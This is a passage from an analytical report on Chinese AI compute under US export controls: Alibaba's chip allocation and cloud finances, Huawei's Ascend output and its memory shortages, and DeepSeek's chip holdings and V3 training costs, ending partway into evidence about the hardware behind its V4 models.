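A cloud company can use an advanced chip to train its own model, to run that model and sell the answers, or to rent to customers who train or run models themselves. Renting brings in money immediately, while training brings in none until the model is finished and starts attracting customers to the other two services.

Alibaba's figures give a rough estimate of the revenue it loses by using servers to train its own models. Its finance chief said in August that servers with AI chips typically earn back their cost within three years and last five. Servers that cost 10 billion yuan would therefore bring in about 3.3 billion yuan a year from customers, and Alibaba gives up roughly that much each year it reserves them for training Qwen. Any savings from better models have to be weighed against this lost revenue.

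Alibaba puts its own Qwen models first when it allocates chips. In November 2025 its managers said their first priority was to keep improving their foundation models (the large general models on which other products rest), according to StatementDog's summary, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Next came Bailian, also called Model Studio, the platform through which Alibaba sells access to models. Other customers received chips according to how valuable they were. A year later Wu said T-Head's best chips would likewise go first to Alibaba's own models and to "key deep cooperation partners", in Yicai Global's wording. For inference, the company will buy various other chips, including some from other Chinese makers.

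This order resembles Tencent's, but Alibaba's cloud grew much faster. One reason is that Alibaba sells its models' output as well as time on its chips, so a chip that runs Qwen for a paying customer serves both aims. Another is that it had its own Zhenwu chips to rent out, which US rules on Nvidia sales could not take away. More than 650 customers had used them in its cloud by early August.

The shortage has also made the cloud business more profitable. Alibaba's finance chief credited part of the cloud's higher margin in August to "robust pricing power" in a market short of supply, and Wu said the company had cut back low-margin work. Based on contracts in preparation, Wu expected demand to keep exceeding supply. Alibaba did not say on that call how many customers were waiting, but some are paying early to secure a place. Alibaba's (2026) results for the September quarter list higher prepayments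 by cloud customers among the factors that limited its cash outflow.

### Spending and cash

In February 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to invest 380 billion yuan, more than $53 billion, in cloud and AI over three years. By the end of June 2026 it had spent 190 billion yuan of that, according to StatementDog's summary of the August call. Capital spending in the September quarter was 50.5 billion yuan. At that rate Alibaba would spend the rest by around the middle of 2027, more than half a year early.

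| | Quarter to June 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (billion yuan) | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Growth in cloud revenue on the year before | 45% | 53% |
| Revenue from AI products (billion yuan) | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Free cash flow (billion yuan) | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Capital spending rose 60 per cent from a year earlier but fell by a quarter from the June figure. Alibaba had attributed the June figure partly to the timing of purchases, increased buying of ordinary processors and higher component prices. Operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan in the September quarter, less than a third of what the company spent on equipment and buildings. The reported net profit of 64.4 billion yuan overstates its means, because much of it came from investment gains. Without those gains and other one-off items, net profit was 19.9 billion yuan.

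Alibaba can sustain such cash outflows for some time. It held 487.9 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of September, about fourteen times the quarter's outflow, though it has debts to repay. In August it launched a share sale of about $10 billion to pay for computing infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

Chan puts Microsoft's capital spending on AI in 2025 at about $80 billion, roughly one and a half times what Alibaba had pledged for three years. Alibaba has since increased its spending, but the $7.5 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026 was still well under half of Microsoft's quarterly average in 2025. Microsoft could also spend its money on Blackwell chips, which Alibaba could not lawfully buy.

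### The warning of November 2026

In September Alibaba announced that it would expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Two months later, after the US rule on foreign data centres, Wu said the company might lower both that target and its capital spending, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會* (2026). In the summer he had said spending would exceed the original plan, according to AWP's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*.

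Wu told investors to expect cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 per cent in the financial year that begins in April 2027. He expects growth to exceed 50 per cent again in the second half of 2028. T-Head's production is to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028, which he thinks will be the two tightest years for computing power in China. Alibaba would therefore lose foreign capacity immediately and receive most of the domestic replacement a year or more later.

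He kept the company's long-term target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030. That leaves little room for a slow year. AI products made up 49 per cent of recurring external cloud revenue in the September quarter, according to CFi.CN's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), so the total was about 36.5 billion yuan, or some $22 billion a year. From there:

($100 billion ÷ $22 billion)^(1 ÷ 3.9 years) ≈ 1.48

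External revenue has to grow by about 48 per cent a year until 2030. If it grows by only 30 per cent in the year Wu warned about, it must average about 55 per cent a year for the rest of the period, or just under 50 per cent if it grows by 45 per cent that year. The target is still achievable on his own forecast, provided that T-Head's output rises on time and customers want the new capacity at prices like today's, both of which depend on factories that Alibaba does not control.

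### What a smaller firm could copy

A start-up could not reproduce T-Head. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the firm needs a thousand or half a million, and Alibaba can spread that cost over its own data centres and hundreds of customers. A start-up would also have to persuade a foundry with little spare capacity to make its chips. Chan lists lack of capital and lack of chips among the main limits on Chinese start-ups.

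A smaller firm can use Alibaba's chips without designing its own. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July T-Head published the software for Zhenwu and began to rent out supernodes through the public cloud. A small team can now adapt its code to Zhenwu and pay for machines as it needs them. However, Alibaba trains a rival model and gives that model its best chips first, so the smaller firm has access in ordinary times but little protection in a shortage. A partner that Alibaba values highly, or in which it holds a stake, may do better.

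Smaller firms can much more easily imitate the practice of running inference on cheap or mixed chips and saving the best chips for training. It takes engineers to maintain several versions of the software, but a start-up with one main model has fewer versions to maintain than Alibaba does. A smaller firm can also avoid part of the training bill by adapting Qwen 3.8 Max, whose parameters Alibaba has published, at a fraction of the cost of training its own model. This helps companies that build applications much more than labs that hope to overtake Qwen.

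The cloud business is the hardest part to copy. When Alibaba finishes a training run, it can rent the same chips to a carmaker the next week, and customers who pay in advance help fund the next purchase. A start-up that buys 10,000 chips for a model can only use them to serve its own users between runs.

### The Pentagon's list

Alibaba's size has also drawn attention in Washington. On 8 June 2026 the US Department of Defense added it to the list of "Chinese military companies" required by Section 1260H of a defence law. The Pentagon said that Alibaba was affiliated with the state body that supervises China's government-owned companies and contributed to the defence industry through its ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

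Alibaba denied the charge and sued in federal court in California later that month. It said it had no relationship with the state-assets body and held no military licence. Every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules, and Alibaba's petition argued that "a regulator is not an affiliate". The Pentagon had posted a version of the list in February and withdrawn it within minutes. Alibaba complained that it then submitted detailed evidence and never received an answer, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*. Among other companies that sued, Xiaomi was removed from the list, while a judge ruled against the drone maker DJI, which has appealed.

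The listing bars the Pentagon from signing new contracts with Alibaba from 30 June 2026. Alibaba has also lost some of its American lobbyists because the Pentagon may not deal with firms that lobby for listed companies, according to AFP's *Alibaba Sues Pentagon Over Blacklist Designation* (2026). Neither effect limits Alibaba's chip supply. Tencent has been on the same list since 2025 and kept buying Nvidia chips whenever the general rules allowed it.

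Investors worry more about what might follow, because they widely see the list as a possible first step towards trade restrictions. Being added to the Entity List would do far more damage, since T-Head could then lose access to the American software that most of the industry uses to design chips.

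## Huawei: barred from buying, maker of the substitute

Huawei has been on the US Entity List since May 2019. In 2020 BIS also required a licence for chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American equipment. Huawei could then no longer order openly from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. It therefore could not buy Nvidia's weakened chips before the next ban, as Tencent did in 2023 and 2025. Instead, it stockpiled parts and assembled them into its own Ascend chips. Companies that lost access to Nvidia became its customers, so Huawei's Ascend output now affects Tencent, Alibaba and the start-up labs too.

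### The stored dies and memory

An AI chip package consists mainly of one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one die. The 910C, its main product in 2025, has two dies and eight HBM stacks.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of the controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought them for roughly $500 million through Sophgo, which Epoch calls a shell company. That is about $170 a die, a small fraction of the price of a finished accelerator. The dies are enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by mid-2026.

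Huawei's memory came mostly from Samsung. On 2 December 2024, after months of press reports that the move was coming, BIS announced controls on sales of HBM to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. Samsung, which had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers, shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, out of its total of 11.4 million. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, by the same count. Patel and colleagues describe the limit as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E, but Epoch AI finds that most of the stored memory was HBM2E, so buyers evidently did not expect to keep getting that grade either.

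Epoch AI estimates how much was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, that Huawei received 80 per cent of the total, and that one package in five fails during assembly:

- Huawei's share: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB
- used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs: 122 million GB
- left over: 45 million GB, or enough for about 280,000 910Cs

It adds 150,000 910Cs to account for memory smuggled in during 2025, and calls this part highly speculative. The estimate rests on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, and on an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. Patel and colleagues, who exposed the trade, say the two companies shipped the memory attached to chips that did not work. They believe this channel has closed.

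Huawei's stockpile is less flexible than Tencent's. Tencent can use an H800 for any job, but Huawei can use its old Samsung stacks only to build more 910Cs, because its newer Ascend 950DT needs stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. Epoch AI expects the stock to be gone by the end of 2026, and supply appears tight. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a November report in The Information that Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. The report also described smugglers moving HBM through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors.

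### Why memory runs out before dies

SMIC, China's leading foundry, now makes Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues put its advanced capacity at about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 (a wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into many dies). They argue that 20,000 a month would be plenty for Huawei and refer to "millions" of dies a month. That is too high, because a wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers give at most 1.6 million a month before any defects.

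Defects remove most of those. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates that only 5 to 20 per cent of Ascend chips come out usable. At 12.5 per cent:

1.6 million × 0.125 × 12 months = 2.4 million good dies a year, or 1.2 million 910Cs

So Huawei would have dies for over a million chips even with a poor yield and a third of SMIC's advanced lines, but Chinese memory would be enough for far fewer. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

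HBM is hard to make because a factory has to stack thin memory dies and join them with thousands of vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers succeeds 95.5 per cent of the time, 69 per cent of stacks work. At 85 per cent a layer, only 27 per cent do. Reported yields are close to these figures. Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield on HBM3E, a recent generation, at 20 to 30 per cent, against around 70 per cent at the market leader SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One source said CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation. CXMT was going ahead despite the low yield because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

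Beijing's requests are further evidence of this. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues.

Huawei has partly designed around the shortage. Its Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same dies. The 950PR uses slower memory, probably a variant of phone memory, and reads 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage of inference when a model processes the whole prompt at once. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads, so slow memory matters less. The 950DT has HBM and reads 4 terabytes a second. It handles decoding, the token-by-token writing of the answer, which depends on fast memory.

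### Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026

Forecasters use different units. The Institute for Progress counts in equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chip, and treats five 910Cs as one B300. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) puts the H200's processing power about 32 per cent above the 910C's, which makes a 910C worth 0.76 of an H100. The table uses that figure to convert the estimates to H100 equivalents, and counts a 950 as half an H100.

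| Source | Main assumption | Huawei in 2026 | In H100e | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Chinese HBM only, no smuggling | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | 190,000 to 230,000 | over 5 million 910Cs if memory were unlimited |
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | Range of two outside forecasts | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 240,000 to 610,000 | 6.89 million B300-equivalents for US firms |
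| McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, middle case | One million chips, half of them 910Cs | 1 million chips | 630,000 | under 3% of Nvidia |
| McGuire, high case | Twice as many | 2 million chips | 1.3 million | 4% of Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Every known source of memory | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 | 23 million H100e for Nvidia |

These estimates partly rely on the same sources. The low end of the Institute for Progress range is SemiAnalysis's forecast converted to another unit, and the high end is Bloomberg's. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's factory capacity. An error in SemiAnalysis's view of Chinese memory would therefore affect several rows.

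Most of the distance between the lowest estimate and Epoch's comes from the 950PR. In 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei went ahead with it, and planned about 750,000 950PRs for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI counts them in full, along with chips that contain foreign memory:

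| Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese (950PR) | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| Foreign HBM, stored or smuggled (mostly 910C) | 510,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| Chinese HBM (950DT) | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |

The bottom row now looks optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, written after CXMT's results of 30 October, reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume and that Huawei does not say who makes its own HBM. If the 240,000 chips slip into 2027, Huawei's total falls to about 760,000 H100e, still a little over 3 per cent of Nvidia's. The foreign memory is a bigger problem for 2027, because Huawei will have to replace over two fifths of this year's computing power before its output can grow.

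Analysts have also disagreed about whether SMIC can make good dies in quantity. The Institute for Progress noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of an Ascend chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, so Huawei might not yet have been making chips from Chinese parts in volume. McGuire saw another sign of trouble in Huawei's published plans, because the 950 has less computing power than the 910C it follows.

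Epoch AI's explanation for the weaker chip is that Huawei accepted it so that SMIC could make enough of them. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a 70 per cent yield. At the same density of defects, about 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, against 35 per cent of the 950's, which are about 400 square millimetres. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give about 50 good dies instead of 14. This explanation fits McGuire's suspicion that SMIC was struggling. But SMIC does seem to be making the 950PR, since customers had samples in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

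Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in 2026 that the company estimates its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but he gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. The claim is probably true, because Nvidia was by then selling very little there. Xu also conceded that a single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best chips, and said Huawei had no plan to export in bulk because it could not meet demand at home.

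### Epoch AI's projection to 2031

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, without the 950PR or any foreign memory. It splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it attaches to each gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 times more HBM × 2.7 times more computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would narrow its memory gap with Nvidia considerably as CXMT expands, but would then lose most of that gain because Nvidia's chips improve faster. In 2028 it would make about 1 million H100 equivalents, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for decoding, the figure would be 3.2 per cent.

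Smuggling memory would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. In a scenario Epoch calls implausible, Huawei obtains ten times as much foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese suppliers can provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and reaches only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

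Huawei's later progress depends heavily on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area. SMIC cannot print much smaller transistors without lithography machines that it is barred from buying. Huawei began using the technique in phone chips in 2026, plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030, and aims to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process by 2031. Stacking is much harder for AI chips because they are larger. In Epoch's example, half of all two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 per cent of two-layer chips with dies of 800 square millimetres would. Epoch expects Nvidia to stack dies too, in 2028, using better transistors.

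### Who gets the Ascends

Huawei keeps a good part of its output. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, mainly from satellite images of the buildings and their cooling equipment, that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e of 910Bs and 910Cs, up from 19,000 in mid-2025. Horinger has about a seventh of the computing power of all the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2025, and Huawei has other sites. Its capacity is only 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the American data centre that Epoch AI's *AI chips* ranks as the world's largest. Huawei trains its own Pangu models and rents out Ascends through its cloud, and outsiders cannot tell how much of Horinger is used for each.

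Officials influence where the other chips go, mostly by putting pressure on buyers. Khan and colleagues describe procurement mandates, limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, and the 2025 bans on buying the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D. State-backed data centres therefore have little choice but to buy Chinese chips. Khan and colleagues also suggest that Beijing might respond to a complete US ban by sending Ascends to DeepSeek and other skilled labs, because they would do more than state users to improve Huawei's software. They say the government had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, and that this contributed to a failed training run. Their account is plausible, but it relies on press reports, comes from an American think tank that opposes chip sales, and does not show how many chips any buyer received.

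The internet groups became more eager buyers in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 model, which runs on Ascends, led Chinese cloud companies to bring their orders forward, and the price of the 950PR rose by about 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reports that the price of the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) a card. Counting each card as half an H100, that is about $74,000 per H100 equivalent (H100e), compared with the $44,000 an H100 originally sold for. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI had assumed, the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar, but at the new price it offers about half as much.

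A start-up lab that wanted 10,000 of these cards would have to pay over $370 million for the equivalent of 5,000 H100s. If Huawei also asked it to supply its own memory, the lab would need grey-market contacts and would have to accept legal risk. Renting is the realistic option for most small firms, and few have said much about using Ascends for training. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that Zhipu was the only notable lab whose training documents mention them.

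Huawei has the largest market share of any Chinese chip designer, according to Epoch AI, but buyers have some alternatives. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer whose products are popular with ByteDance, aims to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But Cambricon also depends on SMIC's lines and the same scarce HBM, so customers who leave Huawei for a smaller maker mostly face the same shortages. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent by 2028.

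### Do the controls build up Chinese chipmakers?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei a market it could not have won from Nvidia, and there is a fair amount of evidence for this. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 so that Huawei could tune its software, and did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which labs with no better choice use Huawei's Ascend chips intensively and expose faults in the CANN software, Huawei fixes them, and the improved chips attract more labs.

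Huawei is also developing its own memory. At a San Francisco conference in February 2027, it will present an HBM design with twice the data-connection density of the Korean products now in mass production. Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, relaying a Bloomberg report, cautions that nobody outside the company knows how close the design is to production. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip firms, led by Huawei, had largely overcome the US curbs. That claim is hard to accept given the memory shortage a year later.

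McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind. By his comparison of the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by then, it would have less than half of Nvidia's total. Epoch AI gets almost the same ratio for 2027.

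Both arguments can be right, since critics look at Huawei's growth and McGuire at its distance from Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend shipments rose from 507,000 in 2024 to about 800,000 in 2025 and an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's unit sales grew more slowly, by Epoch AI's estimates, from 4.5 million in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. But Nvidia's chips are improving much faster than Huawei's, and even in McGuire's high case Huawei's output, measured in computing power, falls from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. The main policy question is how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused, and different controls affect that growth differently. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while the limits on HBM, lithography machines and TSMC's services prevent it from making enough chips for them.

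At present, shortages of parts and machines limit Huawei more than demand does. Xu says that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so extra customers mainly raise its prices. Khan and colleagues conclude that Nvidia chips sold to China would add to the country's computing power without displacing many Ascends. They expect Beijing to keep subsidising chipmakers whatever Washington allows Nvidia to sell. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. That modelled figure is probably too high, but even a fifth of it would be more than three times the number they thought Chinese HBM could support.

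The case for selling Nvidia chips to China to hold Huawei back gets stronger if Huawei has spare Ascends to sell. Epoch AI's memory figures suggest that Huawei could come much closer to having them by 2028. If spare Ascends were available, Chinese labs would have a real choice, and the code they had already moved to CANN would be one reason to stay with Huawei. For now, Epoch AI finds that the labs still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

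## DeepSeek: a small company with an early stockpile

People who doubt that the controls work usually point to DeepSeek, a start-up lab in Hangzhou. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests. The company put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, but it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the first US controls.

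### High-Flyer's chips

High-Flyer's first AI supercomputer, Firefly I, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Two years later the fund spent 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on Firefly II, which had about 10,000 A100s, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek's own description of Firefly II, dates its construction to 2021. Counting each A100 as 0.3 of an H100, the 10,000 chips equal about 3,000 H100e.

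DeepSeek's engineers did not design Firefly II for large language models. Most AI models in 2021 fitted easily on one chip, so the engineers bought the cheaper A100 that plugs into a standard server slot. Each chip ran at about 83 per cent of the speed of those in Nvidia's own servers, but the servers cost 60 per cent as much. A simpler network helped bring the cost of the whole cluster down to about half that of Nvidia's design. The links between chips were slow, so the engineers were already writing software to work around them. It combined the chips' corrections on the servers' ordinary processors while the GPUs kept calculating.

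Neither company has published a full count of the chips it bought after that. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a 2024 interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, comes with an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. His best guess was more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. These include the H100, the H800 and the much weaker H20, so 50,000 of them could amount to anywhere from 7,500 to 50,000 H100e.

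The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on restricted Nvidia chips, and repeated the finding in 2026 without giving a number. "Restricted" could describe H800s that DeepSeek bought lawfully in mid-2023 as well as smuggled H100s, so the finding does not show whether DeepSeek broke any rule.

The latest figure comes from a leaked transcript of Liang's May 2026 call with investors. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, puts DeepSeek's computing power at 20,000 "H-equivalents". Bloomberg could not verify the transcript, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions, according to Fortune (2026).

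| Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer on Firefly II, built in 2021 | about 10,000 A100s | 3,000 |
| Patel, 2024 | over 50,000 Hopper chips | 7,500 to 50,000 or more |
| House Select Committee, 2025 and 2026 | "restricted Nvidia chips" | no figure |
| Liang, in the leaked transcript, 2026 | not broken down | 20,000 |

Patel's and Liang's figures are compatible, since about 15,000 H100s or H800s plus 35,000 H20s would make 50,000 chips and roughly 20,000 H100e, but nobody has confirmed such a mix. Liang had a motive to give a low figure, because he was asking for money to buy more chips and US officials had accused his company of holding smuggled ones. If his figure is right, DeepSeek had about a quarter of the computing power of Huawei's Inner Mongolia data centre and less than 2 per cent of Colossus 2's.

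### What the V3 cost figure covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts the work in GPU-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour:

- pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens: 2,664,000
- training on longer documents: 119,000
- post-training: 5,000
- total: 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips

The $5.576 million cost is that total multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes earlier research and test runs, according to DeepSeek's report. Those were substantial; to check a single technique, training with 8-bit numbers, the team trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The figure also excludes salaries and the development of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. Buying the chips would cost much more. At the H100's original retail price, 2,048 of them would cost about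 $90 million before servers and electricity.

Some commentators have doubted the GPU-hours themselves, but they are consistent with the model's size. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

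6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak. This is an ordinary rate for a large training run, so a hidden cluster is not needed to explain the figures.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a similar model from Meta that took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s, about eleven times as many as V3. Meta's model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also about eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so they got roughly the same amount of useful work from each chip-hour. Nearly all of DeepSeek's saving therefore came from calculating less per token, which would have saved computation on any chip.

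### Working around the H800's slow links

Matching Meta's output per chip still took considerable engineering, because the H800's links within a server run at less than half the H100's speed. Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on those links. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so at every mixture-of-experts layer the chips had to send each token's data to the chips holding its chosen experts and then collect the results. This exchange took about as long as the calculation, so doing one after the other would have left the chips waiting about half the time.

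DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe. Developers often divide a large model's layers among groups of chips, so that data passes forward through the groups to make predictions and corrections pass back the other way. DualPipe feeds data in from both ends at once, which gives every chip both a forward and a backward task. The chip can then calculate for one task while sending data for the other. The method needs two copies of the model's parameters, but it lets almost all communication happen while the chips are calculating.

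The team also restricted where a token could go. The links between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second and the links inside a server 160, by DeepSeek's measure, so sending data within a server was 3.2 times as fast. DeepSeek allowed each token to visit experts in at most four servers. The chips send the token's data once to each server and pass it on over the faster internal links. In the time the data takes to reach a server, the internal links can deliver it to about 3.2 experts there:

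4 servers × 3.2 experts ≈ 13 experts

V3 uses eight experts per token, so the internal links have spare capacity. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's processing cores for moving data and programmed them at a lower level than CUDA to control exactly when each transfer happened.

Using 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic halved the memory those numbers took up and in theory doubled the speed. It also caused errors, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In one test the result was wrong by nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek moved the running totals into a more precise format after every 128 numbers and scaled the data in small groups to limit the effect of extreme values. In the trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error in 16-bit training.

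Meta reached about the same output per chip as DeepSeek, but with faster links. The gain from 8-bit arithmetic probably made up for much of the performance DeepSeek lost to the H800's slower links.

### Ascend, and the reports of Blackwells

V3 and the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, attracted so many users that DeepSeek needed a large number of chips to run them. It ran both models on H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). According to DeepSeek's own February 2025 analysis, cited in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, selling access to R1 brought in $562,027 on an average day at a profit margin of 545 per cent, which implies a daily cost of about $87,000. If DeepSeek again priced a chip at $2 an hour, the service occupied about 1,800 H800s around the clock, nearly as many as DeepSeek had used to train V3.

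Huawei was the obvious source of additional chips. Khan and colleagues write that official pressure to use Huawei's Ascend chips contributed to a failed training run at DeepSeek. Their account relies on press reports, and DeepSeek has published nothing about such a failure. In August 2025 the company said that a number format it used was meant for the "next-generation domestic chips". Shares in Chinese chipmakers rose sharply, though Geopolitechs doubted that DeepSeek had committed to Chinese hardware.

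That December The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on smuggled Nvidia chips. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) summarises the report but does not identify The Information's sources. Buyers had allegedly ordered 2,000 to 2,300 Blackwell chips (B100s and B200s) for "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, then taken the equipment apart and shipped it to China disguised as other goods. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such data centres and called the idea "far-fetched", but said it pursues every tip. According to PhoneArena, DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C.

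In February 2026 the accusation came from the US government, when a senior Trump administration official anonymously told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official said Washington expected that the company would remove technical signs of the chips' use before release, but would not explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The administration was divided over chip sales to China at the time, and the claim helped officials who wanted fewer of them.

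### Traces in the V4 models

DeepSeek released V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro in April 2026. Seven months later, Unemployment Labs, a non-profit group led by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The paper presents evidence about the models' origin that anyone with their parameters can check.

A developer fills a new model with random numbers before training it. A formula generates them, and the order in which a chip places them in the model depends on how many processing cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of their starting values. The researchers generated starting values for about 6 trillion combinations of settings and looked for any that matched the finished models.

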